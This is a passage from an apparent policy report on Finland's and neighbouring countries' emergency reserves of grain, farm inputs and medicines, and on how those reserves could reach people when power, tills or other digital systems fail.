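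Milling also affects how long a grain reserve lasts. White flour uses about three-quarters of the wheat kernel, so 60 kg of wheat makes 45 kg of white flour or nearly 60 kg of wholemeal. In a shortage, a government could order mills to make only wholemeal. Oats lose roughly 30% of their weight when the husk is removed, and outsiders cannot tell whether the agency allows for this when it converts tonnes of oats into months of supply.

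Finland normally has far more grain than the state owns. The economic research institute PTT (2025) estimates that grain stocks cover on average about half of yearly domestic use. This year's harvest is about 3.2 million tonnes, and up to a third of the 1.1 million tonnes of oats will go abroad, according to MTK. If the other 2.8 million tonnes or so are used in Finland, stocks would average about 1.4 million tonnes, or 250 kg per person. That is four times the state stock and could feed everyone for about nine months on grain alone.

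However, most of it is animal feed. People could eat much of the barley and oats, but only if farmers slaughtered a large share of their animals before the animals ate the grain. Someone would also have to collect the grain from thousands of farms. Stocks also vary around the average by season, and would be nearly empty if the failure came in August.

### What other countries hold

The United Kingdom has no national food stockpiles and no current plans to create them, as the minister Angela Eagle told Parliament in April 2026 (Eagle (2026), *Food Supply*). The government relies on domestic farming and a wide range of foreign suppliers. This protects the country well against one failed harvest or one closed port, but it leaves people with no national reserve to draw on if trade and logistics stop altogether.

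Turkey's state grain board holds large stocks but uses them to manage the market. In February 2026 it offered 3.9 million tonnes of maize, barley and wheat for sale to steady prices and supply flour, pasta and feed producers, according to Milling MEA's *Turkey mobilises nearly 4MMT of grain stocks to curb inflation*. That is about 45 kg per person, compared with about 60 kg in Finland's whole state stock. Frequent sales keep warehouse staff in practice and the grain fresh, but a crisis could follow soon after a large sale. Finland's reserve is smaller in total but less likely to be empty when people need it.

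Switzerland requires companies to hold several months' supply of staple foods as obligation stocks, a system it also uses for diesel. The food is spread over many warehouses but remains part of ordinary trade.

### How long grain keeps

Grain keeps well when it is dry and cool, because moulds and insects need moisture and warmth. The usual limit for safe storage is about 14% water. Below that, in a cool, clean silo, wheat stays good enough for bread for several years and edible for longer. White flour keeps for perhaps a year, and wholemeal for less because its oils go rancid. This is the main reason to store grain rather than flour, even though grain needs a mill.

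A grain store needs a sound roof, protection from rats and birds, thermometers in the grain, and a fan. A rise in temperature is the first warning of mould or insects, and staff respond by blowing cold air through the silo. In a Finnish winter this can cool the grain enough to stop insects from breeding. Grain that is already dry and cold can usually go without power for weeks or months, so a power cut could block access to the reserve long before the grain spoils.

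The new harvest is much more vulnerable. Finnish grain is often too wet to store when it is harvested and can spoil within days, so buyers check every load. The trading company Hankkija measures moisture with an analyser, allows a deviation of 0.3 percentage points and charges for drying (*Viljan laatuhinnoittelu*, 2026).

Drying a tonne of grain from 20% to 14% moisture removes about 70 kg of water and takes very roughly 10 litres of oil. A harvest of 3.2 million tonnes would need about 32 million litres, or 800 lorry loads, nearly all of it within a few weeks. Some dryers burn wood chips, but their fans still need electricity. A country could have a full reserve in August and still lose much of the next year's food because the dryers had no power.

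### From the silo to bread

A large mill cleans the grain, dampens it, grinds it between steel rollers and sieves out the flour. This takes about 75 kilowatt-hours of electricity per tonne. The mill in the earlier example grinds 3,000 tonnes a month, the normal grain consumption of 450,000 people. It would need a generator of over 300 kilowatts burning about 65,000 litres of diesel a month, which is less than two lorry loads.

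So fuel is unlikely to be the main obstacle. It would be harder to find a generator of that size, an electrician to connect it, and millers who can set the machines without the control system. Oats, which made up most of Finland's 2023 purchase, need extra machinery to remove the husk and heat the kernels so they don't go rancid.

The bakery is the easiest step to skip, since households with heat and clean water can bake their own bread or cook porridge. Industrial bakeries also need yeast, salt and packaging. In April 2026 the National Emergency Supply Agency warned that a shortage of plastic raw materials could affect food supply within months. It also said preparedness needs to improve in several areas, including grocery shops and the water supply.

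Every step of the grain supply chain is becoming more dependent on software. Each load of grain travels with a waybill called a grain passport, and *Viljaketjun vastuullisuusselvitys* (Vilppula, 2026), a study for the agency, reports that companies expect digital versions to replace the paper one within a few years. A mill that kept paper forms could go on accepting grain during an outage. Without them, it would have to improvise a record of whose grain it had received so that it could pay farmers later.

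Finland's largest joint exercise for companies and authorities in 2026 focused on food supply and involved more than 180 organisations and 750 people. The announcement by the agency Huoltovarmuuskeskus, *TIETO26-valmiusharjoitus testaa yritysten ja viranomaisten kykyä varmistaa elintarvikehuolto eskaloituvassa konfliktissa* (2026), describes food supply chains as largely digitalised and cites a study that rated critical food companies below the cross-industry average for cyber security.

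### Why northern Sweden needs mobile mills

Northern Sweden has bakeries but hardly any mills. Jordbruksverket, the Swedish Board of Agriculture, counted 193 bakeries and pastry shops in the four northernmost counties. The established bakeries buy finished flour and have no milling equipment. Five small firms make some flour or crushed grain, but the nearest sizeable mill is in Västerås, hundreds of kilometres to the south.

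Hauling grain south for milling and flour back north would defeat the purpose of a northern reserve. In a war, the armed forces would fill the roads and railways with troops, fuel and ammunition, and an enemy could cut the routes. The army also prefers to receive food that is ready to cook. The Board therefore recommended mobile mills and suggested storing them with the grain.

Mobile mills can go where the people and grain are, but each one is small. A mill that grinds 500 kg an hour for 16 hours a day would produce 8 tonnes, enough for the normal consumption of about 36,000 people. The four counties have roughly 900,000 inhabitants, so they would need about 25 such mills, or about 100 if people lived on grain alone. These numbers are illustrative, but one or two mills would clearly not be enough. Each mill also needs an engine, fuel, spare parts and someone who has used one before.

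The lack of mills also makes it awkward to rotate stock. Few northern buyers want bread wheat, so companies told the Board that they could sell old stock only as animal feed, at a much lower price. One company was willing to invest in stores for most or all of the region's needs. That would be convenient for the state, but it would put much of the north's grain under one management and probably one stock system. The Board suggested limiting each company's share to protect competition. Such a limit would also reduce the risk of a common-cause failure.

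### What the next harvest needs

A grain harvest is much larger than any reserve. Finland's 2026 harvest of 3.2 million tonnes comes to about 570 kg per person, enough for 21 months if all of it went to feeding people. Even half that harvest would feed the country for more than ten months. Protecting the harvest, which depends on several other goods, may therefore matter more than enlarging the grain stock.

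| Input | If it is missing | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | The field stays empty | Grain from the last harvest, if it still germinates |
| Diesel | No sowing or harvesting on a large scale | None that is quick; skipping the plough saves some |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | A smaller crop | Manure; peas, beans and clover |
| Crop protection | More weeds and disease, depending on the year | Hoeing, crop rotation |
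| Spare parts | One broken bearing can stop a combine harvester | Parts from another machine |
| Machinery software | A machine may refuse to start or clear a fault | Older machines, offline diagnostic tools |

Finland's reserves include sowing seed, feed protein and other inputs, the agency told Koskiahde. Food grain is a poor substitute for seed because age and hot drying reduce germination. A simple test on damp paper shows within about a week how much of a batch will grow.

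Diesel is the input with no real substitute. If a hectare of grain takes about 80 litres, Finland's roughly 880,000 hectares need about 70 million litres a year. Oil for drying the grain brings the total to about 100 million litres, just over a third of the volume Finland pledged to the world market in 2026. A fuel reserve of several months could easily cover this amount if officials set it aside in time.

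Fertiliser is a bigger weakness. Finland used to make much of its own and now relies largely on imports, according to *Kirjallinen kysymys suomalaisesta lannoitetuotannosta ja ruoantuotannon huoltovarmuudesta* (Koulumies, 2026), a member of parliament's question to the government. *Kokoomuksen Risikko* (Kokoomuksen eduskuntaryhmä, 2026) announced that the September 2026 budget talks had started a study of making more ammonia, the basis of nitrogen fertiliser, in Finland. Peas and beans reduce the need for fertiliser because they take nitrogen from the air. They would also replace some of the imported feed protein that livestock farming depends on (Huoltovarmuuskeskus, *Suomen on vahvistettava omavaraisuutta kasviproteiinin tuotannossa*, 2026).

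Machinery software is harder to store than any of these. Farmers can steer without satellite guidance, but many newer tractors and combines control the engine and hydraulics electronically, and some repairs require the manufacturer's diagnostic program. If that program has to contact a server, spare parts alone may not get the machine running. The state could ask manufacturers for diagnostic programs that work offline, or pay some farmers to keep older machines working.

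### When inputs yield more food than grain

Finland has already used its reserve to grow food. In spring 2022 it released about 8,500 tonnes of barley, oats and spring wheat because the poor 2021 harvest had left farmers short of seed. As food, this grain would have fed the population for less than two days. As seed, it could sow 42,500 hectares at a typical 200 kg per hectare. At 2026 yields of about 3.6 tonnes per hectare, those fields would produce about 155,000 tonnes, enough to feed the country for a month. The gain was smaller if farmers would have found other seed or planted something else.

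Buying nitrogen fertiliser provides more food for the money than buying wheat if each kilogram of nitrogen adds more than about 6 kg of grain to the harvest. This assumes that wheat costs €0.22 per kg and nitrogen €1.31, the price in the Swedish cost study (1.31 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 6). If each kilogram of nitrogen adds 15 kg of grain, €1,000 buys either 4,500 kg of wheat or 760 kg of nitrogen, which adds about 11,400 kg to the harvest.

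By the same threshold, a fertiliser stock does no better than a grain stock when it only tops up an almost normal supply. The first kilograms of nitrogen on a field might add 20 kg of grain each, but each further kilogram adds less. Farmers normally stop at about the point where the last kilogram adds just enough grain to pay for itself, which at these prices is the same 6 kg. The large gains come when imports have stopped and the fields would otherwise get almost no nitrogen.

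Inputs also work only in combination. Farmers cannot spread fertiliser without diesel, and they need seed as well. Weather can ruin a crop even when all the inputs are available. Heavy rain and long dry spells will become more common in the coming decades, and Huoltovarmuuskeskus' *Ilmastonmuutos haastaa maa- ja metsätalouden huoltovarmuutta* (2026) particularly emphasises drainage and irrigation. Stored grain carries none of these risks, which is a good reason not to spend the whole budget on inputs.

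The most important limit is time. Fertiliser provides no food until the September harvest, so the best mix of food and fertiliser reserves depends on when normal supply stops.

| Supply stops in | State of the farm year | Wait for new grain | Most useful reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Harvest in store | 11 months | Food and feed grain, then seed, fertiliser and diesel for spring |
| April | Most fertiliser already on farms, sowing about to begin | 5 months | Diesel and seed at once, grain until September |
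| July | Crops growing | 2 months | Grain, then fuel and parts for harvesting |
| Late August | Stores nearly empty, harvest under way | Days to weeks | Diesel, parts, and power for the dryers |

If people had nothing else to eat, 68 days of state grain would last until early September only if supply stopped after about 25 June. In the October and April cases, people would also need feed grain, household stocks or some continuing food production. The government cannot control when a breakdown happens, so it needs enough grain to feed people until the next harvest and enough farm inputs to make that harvest adequate.

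Farmers must also be able to decide what to sow and how much fertiliser to spread. Many now keep their field records in farm-planning software. If that software also chose the seed, the fertiliser rate and the harvest date, a farmer who lost it would still have seed and fertiliser but might not know how to use them. A printed field plan from the previous year would be a crude guide, but probably good enough for a first crop.

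## Medicine reserves

Few countries could make the medicines they use, so after a breakdown a medicine reserve has to last until factories abroad deliver again. It also has to cover more than a thousand products, many of which cannot replace one another. Finland requires companies and hospitals to hold most of its medicine reserve as obligation stocks. Sweden has relied on voluntary storage, but its authorities now want something close to the Finnish model.

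### Who must hold medicines in Finland

In Finland, manufacturers, importers, hospitals and other health care units must store medicines. So must the Finnish Institute for Health and Welfare, which holds six months' worth of most vaccines in the national programme. The medicines agency, Fimea, supervises them. According to Fimea's *Obligatory storing of medicines*, the duty mainly concerns products for vital drug treatment, general surgery and intensive care. The list Fimea confirmed in May 2025 contains 1,350 products, according to the Finnish Government's 2026 draft bill, *Act amending the Act on Mandatory Reserve Supplies of Medicines*.

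Manufacturers and importers currently have to hold these quantities:

| Medicines | Months of average consumption |
|---|---|
| Antibiotics and other antimicrobials; infusion and nutrition solutions | 10 |
| Medicines for heart disease, high blood pressure, diabetes and thyroid disorders; corticosteroids, painkillers, anaesthetics, antidotes | 6 |
| Medicines for asthma, stomach ulcers, mental illness, epilepsy, Parkinson's disease and eye diseases; blood thinners, immunosuppressants, some veterinary medicines | 3 |

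Hospitals must hold a six-month supply of antimicrobials and of the medicines in the second row. Only hospitals have to store cancer medicines. The required quantity is based on the previous year's sales or consumption, and the whole stock must be kept in Finland. A manufacturer may store imported active ingredients, additives and packaging instead of finished medicine, but these are useful only while the factory runs.

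Some of these periods used to be longer. A bill submitted to the Finnish Parliament in 2008 kept the ten-month period for antimicrobials and infusion fluids, but cut the other ten-month medicines to six months and the six-month medicines to three.

### What companies get for it

The National Emergency Supply Fund pays manufacturers and importers interest on the money tied up in their stocks. The rate is the Bank of Finland's reference rate plus two percentage points, with two more points for infusion and nutrition solutions. Payments rose from €1.7 million in 2023 to €5.4 million in 2025. The formula includes nothing for warehouse rent or for medicines that expire unsold, and the fund does not compensate hospitals.

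The fund bases each payment on the lowest value of the stock in each half of the year. An importer with €1 million of medicines and a total rate of 6% would normally get €30,000 for the half-year, but if its stock falls to €600,000 for one week in February, it gets €18,000. This makes it expensive for a company to release part of its reserve to patients during a brief shortage. The government wants to calculate by quarter, which would raise the importer's payment to €24,000.

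### A reserve in constant use

A company that wants to go below the required level needs permission from Fimea or, in a widespread shortage, a decision by the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health. Fimea granted 406 permits in 2025, all but two of them because of temporary shortages. Most permits from 2021 to 2025 lasted less than three months, and they typically allowed a stock to fall 21–50% below the required level. In 2024, however, most allowed a shortfall of 81–100%, so those reserves could be almost or completely empty.

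The required months of supply are therefore an upper estimate of what is in store on a given day. If the average permit lasted two months, about 68 would be in force at any time (406 × 2/12), or 5% of the products on the list. Reserves of some medicines would probably already be low when a general failure began.

Warehouse staff release and replace these medicines every week, so there is far better evidence that they are usable than there is for grain in an unopened silo. Hospitals may use their own reserves without a permit when a supply disruption makes it necessary. Their stocks are probably the most independent part of the system, because the medicine is already near the patients and hospitals don't have to wait for an order from Helsinki.

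### The bill to update the system

The government last updated the list of substances in 2012. Its draft bill would extend the duty to more medicines, such as cholesterol medicines, mood stabilisers and medicines for inflammatory bowel disease. It would also add HIV medicines, but require three months' supply because ten months would cost too much. To reduce waste, importers would have to hold eight months' supply of other antimicrobials instead of ten.

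Another change concerns hospital tenders. Suppose company A supplies an antibiotic to every public hospital and loses the contract to company B at the start of the year. A must still hold a reserve based on last year's sales, although it has lost most of its buyers. B has no earlier sales, so at first it doesn't have to hold a reserve. The ministry considered making B build up a stock while A reduced its own, but found too many open questions. The draft instead lets Fimea allow A to sell off its reserve if this does not endanger supply. The country would then hold less of that antibiotic until B's sales required it to keep a reserve.

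The government estimates that the longer list will cost the state about €30 million over 2027–2030, but had not yet set aside the money when it wrote the draft. The value of the medicines that companies must store for retail sale would rise from about €170 million to €220 million. Lääketeollisuus ry (2026), the pharmaceutical industry's association, objected to the additional duties. The emergency supply agency, Huoltovarmuuskeskus (2026), supported the new list. Fimea (2026) called the changes medically well justified, but noted that the bill still leaves out treatments for some smaller patient groups.

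The bill was still before parliament on 20 October 2026. SOSTE's *Lääkkeiden saatavuus on turvattava myös poikkeustilanteissa* gave parliament the view of Finland's social and health organisations, which asked for particular attention to long-term illnesses and medicines without easy substitutes. The government wants most of the bill to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Sweden's proposal and EU rules

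In November 2026, Sweden's pharmaceutical benefits agency, TLV, and the national health authority proposed a compulsory reserve of essential medicines, held in Sweden and covering three months of normal consumption. Apteekkari's *Ruotsi haluaa vahvistaa kriisivarautumista* (2026) puts the cost at SEK 128 million a year, about €1.10 per resident. Finland pays companies about €1 per resident, but companies and hospitals there bear other costs. Most of the Swedish reserve could stay in the existing distribution chain, so it would depend on the same warehouses and software as ordinary deliveries.

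This proposal is separate from a 2025 Swedish government bill that would, from January 2027, require regions and municipalities to store medicines and other supplies for the care they provide. Norway requires wholesalers to hold medicine stocks, and Denmark requires this of companies that sell certain critical medicines. In Germany, some contracts for off-patent medicines require six months of stock.

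Building a national reserve of a medicine that is already scarce can leave less for other countries. If Germany, with almost a fifth of the EU's population, built up a six-month reserve of an antibiotic in one year, it would take about 9% of the EU's yearly consumption off the market. The European Commission's March 2025 proposal for a Critical Medicines Act would therefore require national storage rules to be proportionate and not harm other member states. In its July 2025 stockpiling strategy, the Commission aims to coordinate national stocks through a network of member states and to strengthen the EU's shared rescEU reserves. Finland hosts two rescEU reserves, but they are for every country in the scheme.

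The European Parliament approved the Critical Medicines Act on 25 November 2026 by 592 votes to 35. According to the European Parliament's *EU:n lääkealaa koskevat uudet säännöt* (2026), the act supports factories in the EU and allows five or more countries to buy critical medicines together. Factories in Europe would shorten the supply chain, but they would help little if the systems running them had failed.

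Parliament also approved a wider reform of medicines law that requires manufacturers to give early warning of shortages. The reform will also let patients read package leaflets through a QR code. Deutschlandfunk's *Neue Regeln gegen Engpässe bei Medikamenten* (2026) reports that the paper leaflet will stay for now. If paper leaflets are later dropped, a reserve could hold the right medicine in an emergency but no readable instructions for using it.

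### Why medicines are hard to store

Medicines have printed expiry dates, whereas grain loses quality slowly. People can eat oats instead of wheat, and one painkiller can often replace another, but some patients need one substance in one strength. A kidney transplant patient may lose the organ without the right immunosuppressant, and a sudden change of epilepsy medicine can cause seizures. Average availability across all medicines is a poor measure of whether these patients are safe. Even if each of Finland's 1,350 listed products were available 98% of the time, 27 would be missing on a typical day.

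Expiry dates also limit how much stock an importer can rotate. If an antibiotic arrives with 18 months of shelf life left and buyers want at least nine, the importer can hold at most nine months of sales and still sell it all in time. That is too little for the current ten-month stockholding requirement but enough for the proposed eight. Difficulties like this presumably prompted the government's proposal.

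Many vaccines and other biological medicines have to stay between 2 and 8 °C. Cold weather can help during a power cut, but freezing ruins insulin and many vaccines, so staff cannot just leave the boxes outside in winter. They need a cool cellar with a thermometer that someone checks regularly.

Production is also concentrated. For many common generics, a handful of factories, often in China or India, make the active ingredient, and several brands may buy from the same factory. A pharmacy with four brands of an antibiotic may therefore depend on one factory. Buying several brands does little to reduce the risk of losing them all at once unless someone checks where each gets its ingredient.

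### What happens after the expiry date

A medicine may still work after its expiry date, which shows only how long the manufacturer guarantees it under the stated storage conditions. Since 1986 the US armed forces and the Food and Drug Administration have run the Shelf Life Extension Program, which tests expired military stocks to see whether they need replacing.

Lyon and colleagues published the main results of the US Shelf Life Extension Program in the *Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* in 2006. Of 3,005 batches of 122 products, 88% had their expiry dates extended by at least a year, and the average extension was 66 months. In a smaller study from 2012, Cantrell and colleagues tested medicines that had expired 28 to 40 years earlier. Of 14 active ingredients, 12 still had at least 90% of the labelled strength.

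These results strongly support testing old stock before throwing it away. If a reserve replaces an antidote every three years and tests show it keeps for another five and a half, the yearly purchase cost falls by about 65%. This matters most for products that hospitals rarely use and so cannot rotate.

The military medicines were stored properly in sealed packages, so the findings do not apply to an opened bottle from a bathroom cabinet. Results also varied between batches of the same product, so the programme tests each batch separately and repeats the tests. This requires a laboratory with power, reference samples and trained chemists. Injections must remain sterile as well as keep their chemical strength. A longer shelf life also does not add doses, so a six-month supply of tablets will still run out in six months if patients take them at the normal rate.

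### Medicines in pharmacies and at home

Finnish pharmacies must hold enough medicine to meet their usual customers' needs for at least two weeks. In November 2026, the pharmacists' association Apteekkariliitto (2026) and the National Emergency Supply Agency advised people to keep one to two weeks of their regular medicines at home. These stocks are small, but people can use the medicines they have at home without a delivery, prescription system or payment.

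Reimbursement rules make home medicine reserves harder to build up. According to member of parliament Reijonen's *Toimenpidealoite lääkityksen kotivarasta poikkeusoloissa*, patients can refill a three-month supply only when about two weeks remain, and a one-month supply when about five days remain. Someone who buys monthly and always refills as early as possible has between 5 and 35 days of medicine at home, and less than two weeks' worth on about 30% of days. Letting such patients collect one extra two-week supply would fix this, although expensive and cold-stored medicines might need an exception.

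### Insulin

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin themselves and usually become dangerously ill within days without it. Finland has one of the highest rates of the disease in the world, with roughly 50,000 patients. Many people with type 2 diabetes also use insulin, but some of them could manage for a time on tablets and a strict diet.

Unopened insulin typically keeps for two to three years in a refrigerator. Once in use, a pen or vial lasts about four weeks at room temperature. In a 2023 Cochrane review, Richter and colleagues found that some types of unopened human insulin can be kept at up to 25 °C for six months, or at up to 37 °C for two months, without a clinically relevant loss of strength. A power cut is therefore less of a threat than the end of deliveries, as long as the insulin doesn't freeze or overheat.

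Importers must hold six months' supply of diabetes medicines. With another half a month in pharmacies and half a month at home, the country has about seven months' supply if every stock is full. This example assumes that people with type 1 diabetes use half of all insulin, a share invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Decision | Time until people with type 1 diabetes run out |
|---|---|
| Everyone continues as normal | 7 months |
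| Type 1 patients get all of it from the first day | 14 months |
| Type 1 patients get all of it after three months | 11 months |

Each month of delay in rationing insulin shortens survival by a month for people who depend on it completely. Doctors would also have to decide which people with type 2 diabetes could safely stop taking it, and some could not. To ration insulin this way, pharmacies would need a list of patients they could read without the national prescription system.

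Shelf life limits how long an insulin reserve can last. Two to three years after the last delivery, all the insulin in the country would be past its expiry date, however much the state had bought. Storing more would take little space. At 40 units a day each, 50,000 people use 730 million units a year, or about 7,300 litres at the usual strength.

Once the reserve runs out, somebody has to make more insulin. Modern plants grow it in modified yeast or bacteria, purify it and fill it under sterile conditions, and Finland imports what it uses. Insulin can also be made on a smaller scale. During the Second World War, Eva and Victor Saxl extracted it from water buffalo pancreases in occupied Shanghai and kept around 200 people with diabetes alive. By older estimates, one person needs the pancreases of very roughly 30 to 70 pigs a year, so 50,000 people would need 1.5 to 3.5 million pigs. Finland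 slaughters fewer than 2 million a year, and those pigs would need feed grain that people would be eating.

### Finland's protective masks in 2020

Finland's medicine act covers medicines, their ingredients and the devices for giving them, but not protective masks. It therefore did not require importers to hold months' worth of masks and sell them before they expired. The state had its own emergency stock, and it keeps the quantities secret.

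In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the government opened that stock and sent masks to hospitals. *The New York Times* reported that, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, the masks were old but still worked. Age can weaken the elastic straps and the electrostatic charge that helps a respirator filter small particles, so an old mask may look fine and still leak. Still, the reserve gave hospitals protection when much of Europe had too little.

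Finland's attempt to buy more masks and respirators went badly. On 7 April a flight from China brought two million surgical masks and 230,000 respirators. The research institute VTT tested them, and the next day officials announced they were unsuitable for hospitals, though other care services could use them. Finnish media then reported that the National Emergency Supply Agency had agreed mask deals worth about €10 million with two intermediaries from outside the medical supply trade. The agency's chief executive resigned on 10 April.

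Parliament amended the medicine storage act that year, including the section on using reserves in exceptional situations. In June 2021, the National Audit Office published an audit of security of supply during the pandemic, one of the reviews that later informed the reform of the agency. The stricter release rules for medical goods in the 2026 security of supply act also cover protective equipment. But the medicine bill before parliament still does not add masks to the obligation stocks, so it would not require companies to rotate them.

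Masks would be easier to rotate than many medicines. If hospitals used one million a month, and masks kept for five years but buyers wanted at least one year left, suppliers could keep a stock of 48 million fresh. That stock would last almost five months at ten times normal use. The old stockpiled masks of 2020 were still much better than none, and apparently better than many of the new ones. But because they had been left untouched, officials had to find out during the emergency whether they still worked. Even without rotation, officials could have found out earlier through routine testing every year or two.

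## Getting reserves to people when digital systems are down

In 2020 Finland's stored masks at least reached the hospitals, because the phones, warehouse software and lorry bookings all worked. In several failures since then, people could not get goods that were already in the shop or warehouse. Some of these failures had small causes, such as a faulty program in the tills or a cash machine without power. A state can prepare paper substitutes for most of these systems, but few are ready for use today.

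### From a signed order to a meal

Once a government has used its legal power to release a reserve, six things have to work before anyone eats.

| Step | Normal method | Manual substitute | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock records | Warehouse software | A recent printed list, or a count | The Finnish and Swedish stockpiling acts do not require one |
| Order to the warehouse | Email, ordering system | Signed letter and courier, official radio | Ministers can sign on paper; the courier needs an address list |
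| Transport planning | Route and booking software | Fixed routes, a wall map, drivers who know the area | Mostly in the heads of experienced staff |
| Identification | Online registers, bank log-ins | Identity card or driving licence, printed list of residents | Most adults have a card; printed lists are probably rare |
| Payment or rationing | Card network | Cash, offline cards, credit, paper coupons | Partly for cash and cards; neither country appears to keep printed ration cards |
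| Public information | Phones, websites | Radio, notices on doors, loudspeaker vans | Broadcasters can transmit, but many homes have no battery radio |

Nordic Labour Journal reports that private companies own most of the warehouses that hold Finland's state stocks, and that their locations are not public. If the only list of addresses is on a secure server that is down, a courier with a valid order might not know where to drive. Keeping sealed paper copies of the list in a few regional offices would solve this.

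Grain deliveries could be planned by hand because the quantities are modest. Finland's nine-month grain stock comes to about 60 kg per person, or 1.5 kg a week. For 5.6 million people that is 8,600 tonnes a week, or about 290 lorry loads of 30 tonnes. A few dispatchers with a map and a telephone list could manage the resulting forty loads a day. Ordinary grocery deliveries are much harder to plan on paper because a large supermarket sells more than 10,000 products. A state that wanted to distribute food without computers would therefore have to cut the range to perhaps twenty products, and should choose them beforehand.

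### Rationing on paper

Finland rationed food from 1939 to 1954, and did it entirely on paper. During the war years a Ministry of Supply ran the system through a board in each municipality. Rationing of this kind needs no central database, because the coupons themselves carry the information:

1. The municipality gives each resident a card with dated coupons.
2. The shop cuts off a coupon at each sale.
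3. The shop hands the coupons to its wholesaler and gets the same quantity of new goods.
4. The wholesaler uses them to claim more from the mill or the state store.

The coupons replace the sales data that a modern chain uses to restock its shops. They also limit hoarding, since people can no longer buy the goods with money alone. The system is vulnerable to forgery and black-market trading, both common in the 1940s.

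If a clerk needs two minutes to hand out cards to each of Finland's 2.8 million or so households, the work takes about 93,000 hours, which 5,000 clerks could finish in two and a half working days. Officials already do something similar at elections, when they check voters' identity against a list. Designing and printing millions of cards would take much longer, particularly if the printers' systems were down too. Sweden's new supply strategy includes preparations for rationing, and cards printed in advance and kept in each county would be a cheap part of them.

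### Full shelves and dead tills: Coop, 2021

On the evening of Friday 2 July 2021, a criminal group called REvil used a flaw in a program made by the American company Kaseya to send out ransomware, which encrypts files and makes them unusable until the victim pays. IT service firms use the program to manage their customers' computers remotely. Kaseya estimated that the attack hit up to 1,500 businesses around the world.

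The supplier that looked after the tills at the Swedish grocery chain Coop was a Kaseya customer, though Coop itself was not. By Saturday Coop had closed most of its roughly 800 shops, although they had food, staff and electricity. Accepting cash did not solve the problem, because the tills themselves had stopped. Cashiers could not add up prices by hand either, because modern shops keep prices in the till system and on the shelf edge, not on the goods.

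Some shops reopened within days by letting customers scan and pay with Coop's phone app, which ran on a different system. Technicians went from shop to shop to restore the tills in the rest, and nearly all were open again after about a week.

Most Swedes hardly suffered when Coop's shops closed, because they could walk to another chain whose tills ran on different software. This is the best argument for variety in checkout software, but it also limits what the Coop case can show about a general failure. A single program, belonging to a company that Coop had no contract with, closed hundreds of shops in one night. Reserves distributed through those shops could not have reached people while they were closed.

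### A day without power: Spain and Portugal, 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, summarises the work of a 49-member expert panel that published its final report in March 2026. The panel blamed a combination of factors, including gaps in voltage control, oscillations in the grid and power stations that disconnected. Voltage rose quickly, causing more generators to disconnect, which raised the voltage further. According to the trade site Digital Substation, the cascade lasted about 90 seconds and both countries lost their entire load, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal.

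Engineers have to restart a dead grid from power stations that can run without outside electricity. They build a small island of supply around each station, then join the islands together. Spain had eight islands running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest, another trade publication, although some of the first attempts failed and some lines kept tripping. The Portuguese transmission grid was complete again at 00:22, after roughly 12 hours, and the Spanish one at 04:00, after roughly 16.

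Banco de España's *Financial Stability Review* (2025) reports about 55% fewer card payments and cash withdrawals that day than on 7 April, a similar Monday. That figure understates the drop during the blackout itself because it includes a normal morning. Assuming that 40% of a day's transactions usually take place before 12:33, only 5 of every 60 transactions that would normally follow went through, a drop of more than 90%.

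The fall in the amount spent was somewhat smaller. CaixaBank Research estimates that in-person card spending fell by 39% and online spending by about 54% across Spain. BBVA Research's *Spain* (2025) reports a 41% drop in card spending by BBVA customers in the affected areas, and a drop of more than 60% for fashion, health and electronics. Some spending was only delayed, and after two days of catching up, the net fall in online spending was 28%.

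The blackout did not reach the parts of Spain outside the mainland, but online spending fell there too. CaixaBank Research thinks this was probably because the shops' servers were on the peninsula. If so, an islander with power, a working phone and money in the bank could not place an order because a computer hundreds of kilometres away had no electricity. In the terms used earlier, this is a shared cause with an invisible coupling.

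Cash was a partial substitute. Banco de España's *How do we pay when the power goes out?* reports that cash machines with batteries and a network connection ran out of banknotes, while others had notes but no power to dispense them. Withdrawals jumped the next day, and on 29 and 30 April banks and security firms refilled the machines, starting with the most important places. The central bank has since advised households to keep some cash at home, according to GPA's *[Spain] Banco de España advises households to keep a cash reserve*.

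All of this lasted less than a day, and people knew that engineers were working on it, so it is weak evidence of how shops and customers would behave in the second week.

### Two months on paper: Asahi, 2025

The Japanese drinks company Asahi offers better evidence on how long a firm can work by hand. On 29 September 2025, ransomware stopped its systems for ordering and shipping in Japan. The attack did not damage the brewing equipment, and Asahi's six Japanese breweries restarted within the first week, but getting the beer to customers was difficult. Staff took orders by telephone and fax, wrote them down and arranged deliveries by hand, mostly for the best-selling products.

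Asahi's electronic ordering came back in early December, but the company did not expect normal deliveries until February 2026. For two months it handled orders on paper and delivered a reduced range, while some shops and bars ran short. Asahi could do this because it still had people who knew the customers and products, and because the rest of Japan's economy was working, including phones, banks, hauliers and customers' own systems. A general failure would take those away, so Asahi's experience is closer to a best case than a forecast.

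The method Asahi fell back on is nevertheless the one a state would need, with fewer products, larger loads and orders written by people.

### Finland's network of shops with backup power

Finland's main countermeasure is TOIMIVA, a planned network of grocery shops and filling stations that can stay open during a disruption. It will have about 300 shops and 120 filling stations with backup power and other equipment, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Acquisition of pilot shops for the TOIMIVA network continues* (2025). The agency wants every customer to have such a shop within 50 km, or 150 km in very sparsely populated areas, and a filling station within 150–250 km.

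A car that uses 7 litres per 100 km burns 7 litres driving to a shop 50 km away and back. Driving to a filling station 250 km away and back burns 35 litres, most of a 50-litre tank. The stations would therefore mainly help people who live near them and vehicles that already have to pass, such as food lorries. In remote areas, it would make more sense to send one tanker lorry out to the village.

If the whole population depended on the network, each of the 300 shops would serve almost 19,000 people. If households averaged two people and shopped once a week, each shop would have about 110 customers an hour over a twelve-hour day, which a large supermarket can manage. At 1.5 kg of food per person per day, each shop would sell about 28 tonnes daily, or roughly one full lorry load. A shop of ordinary size can store only a few days' stock, so even with a generator it would soon run out of food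 without regular deliveries.

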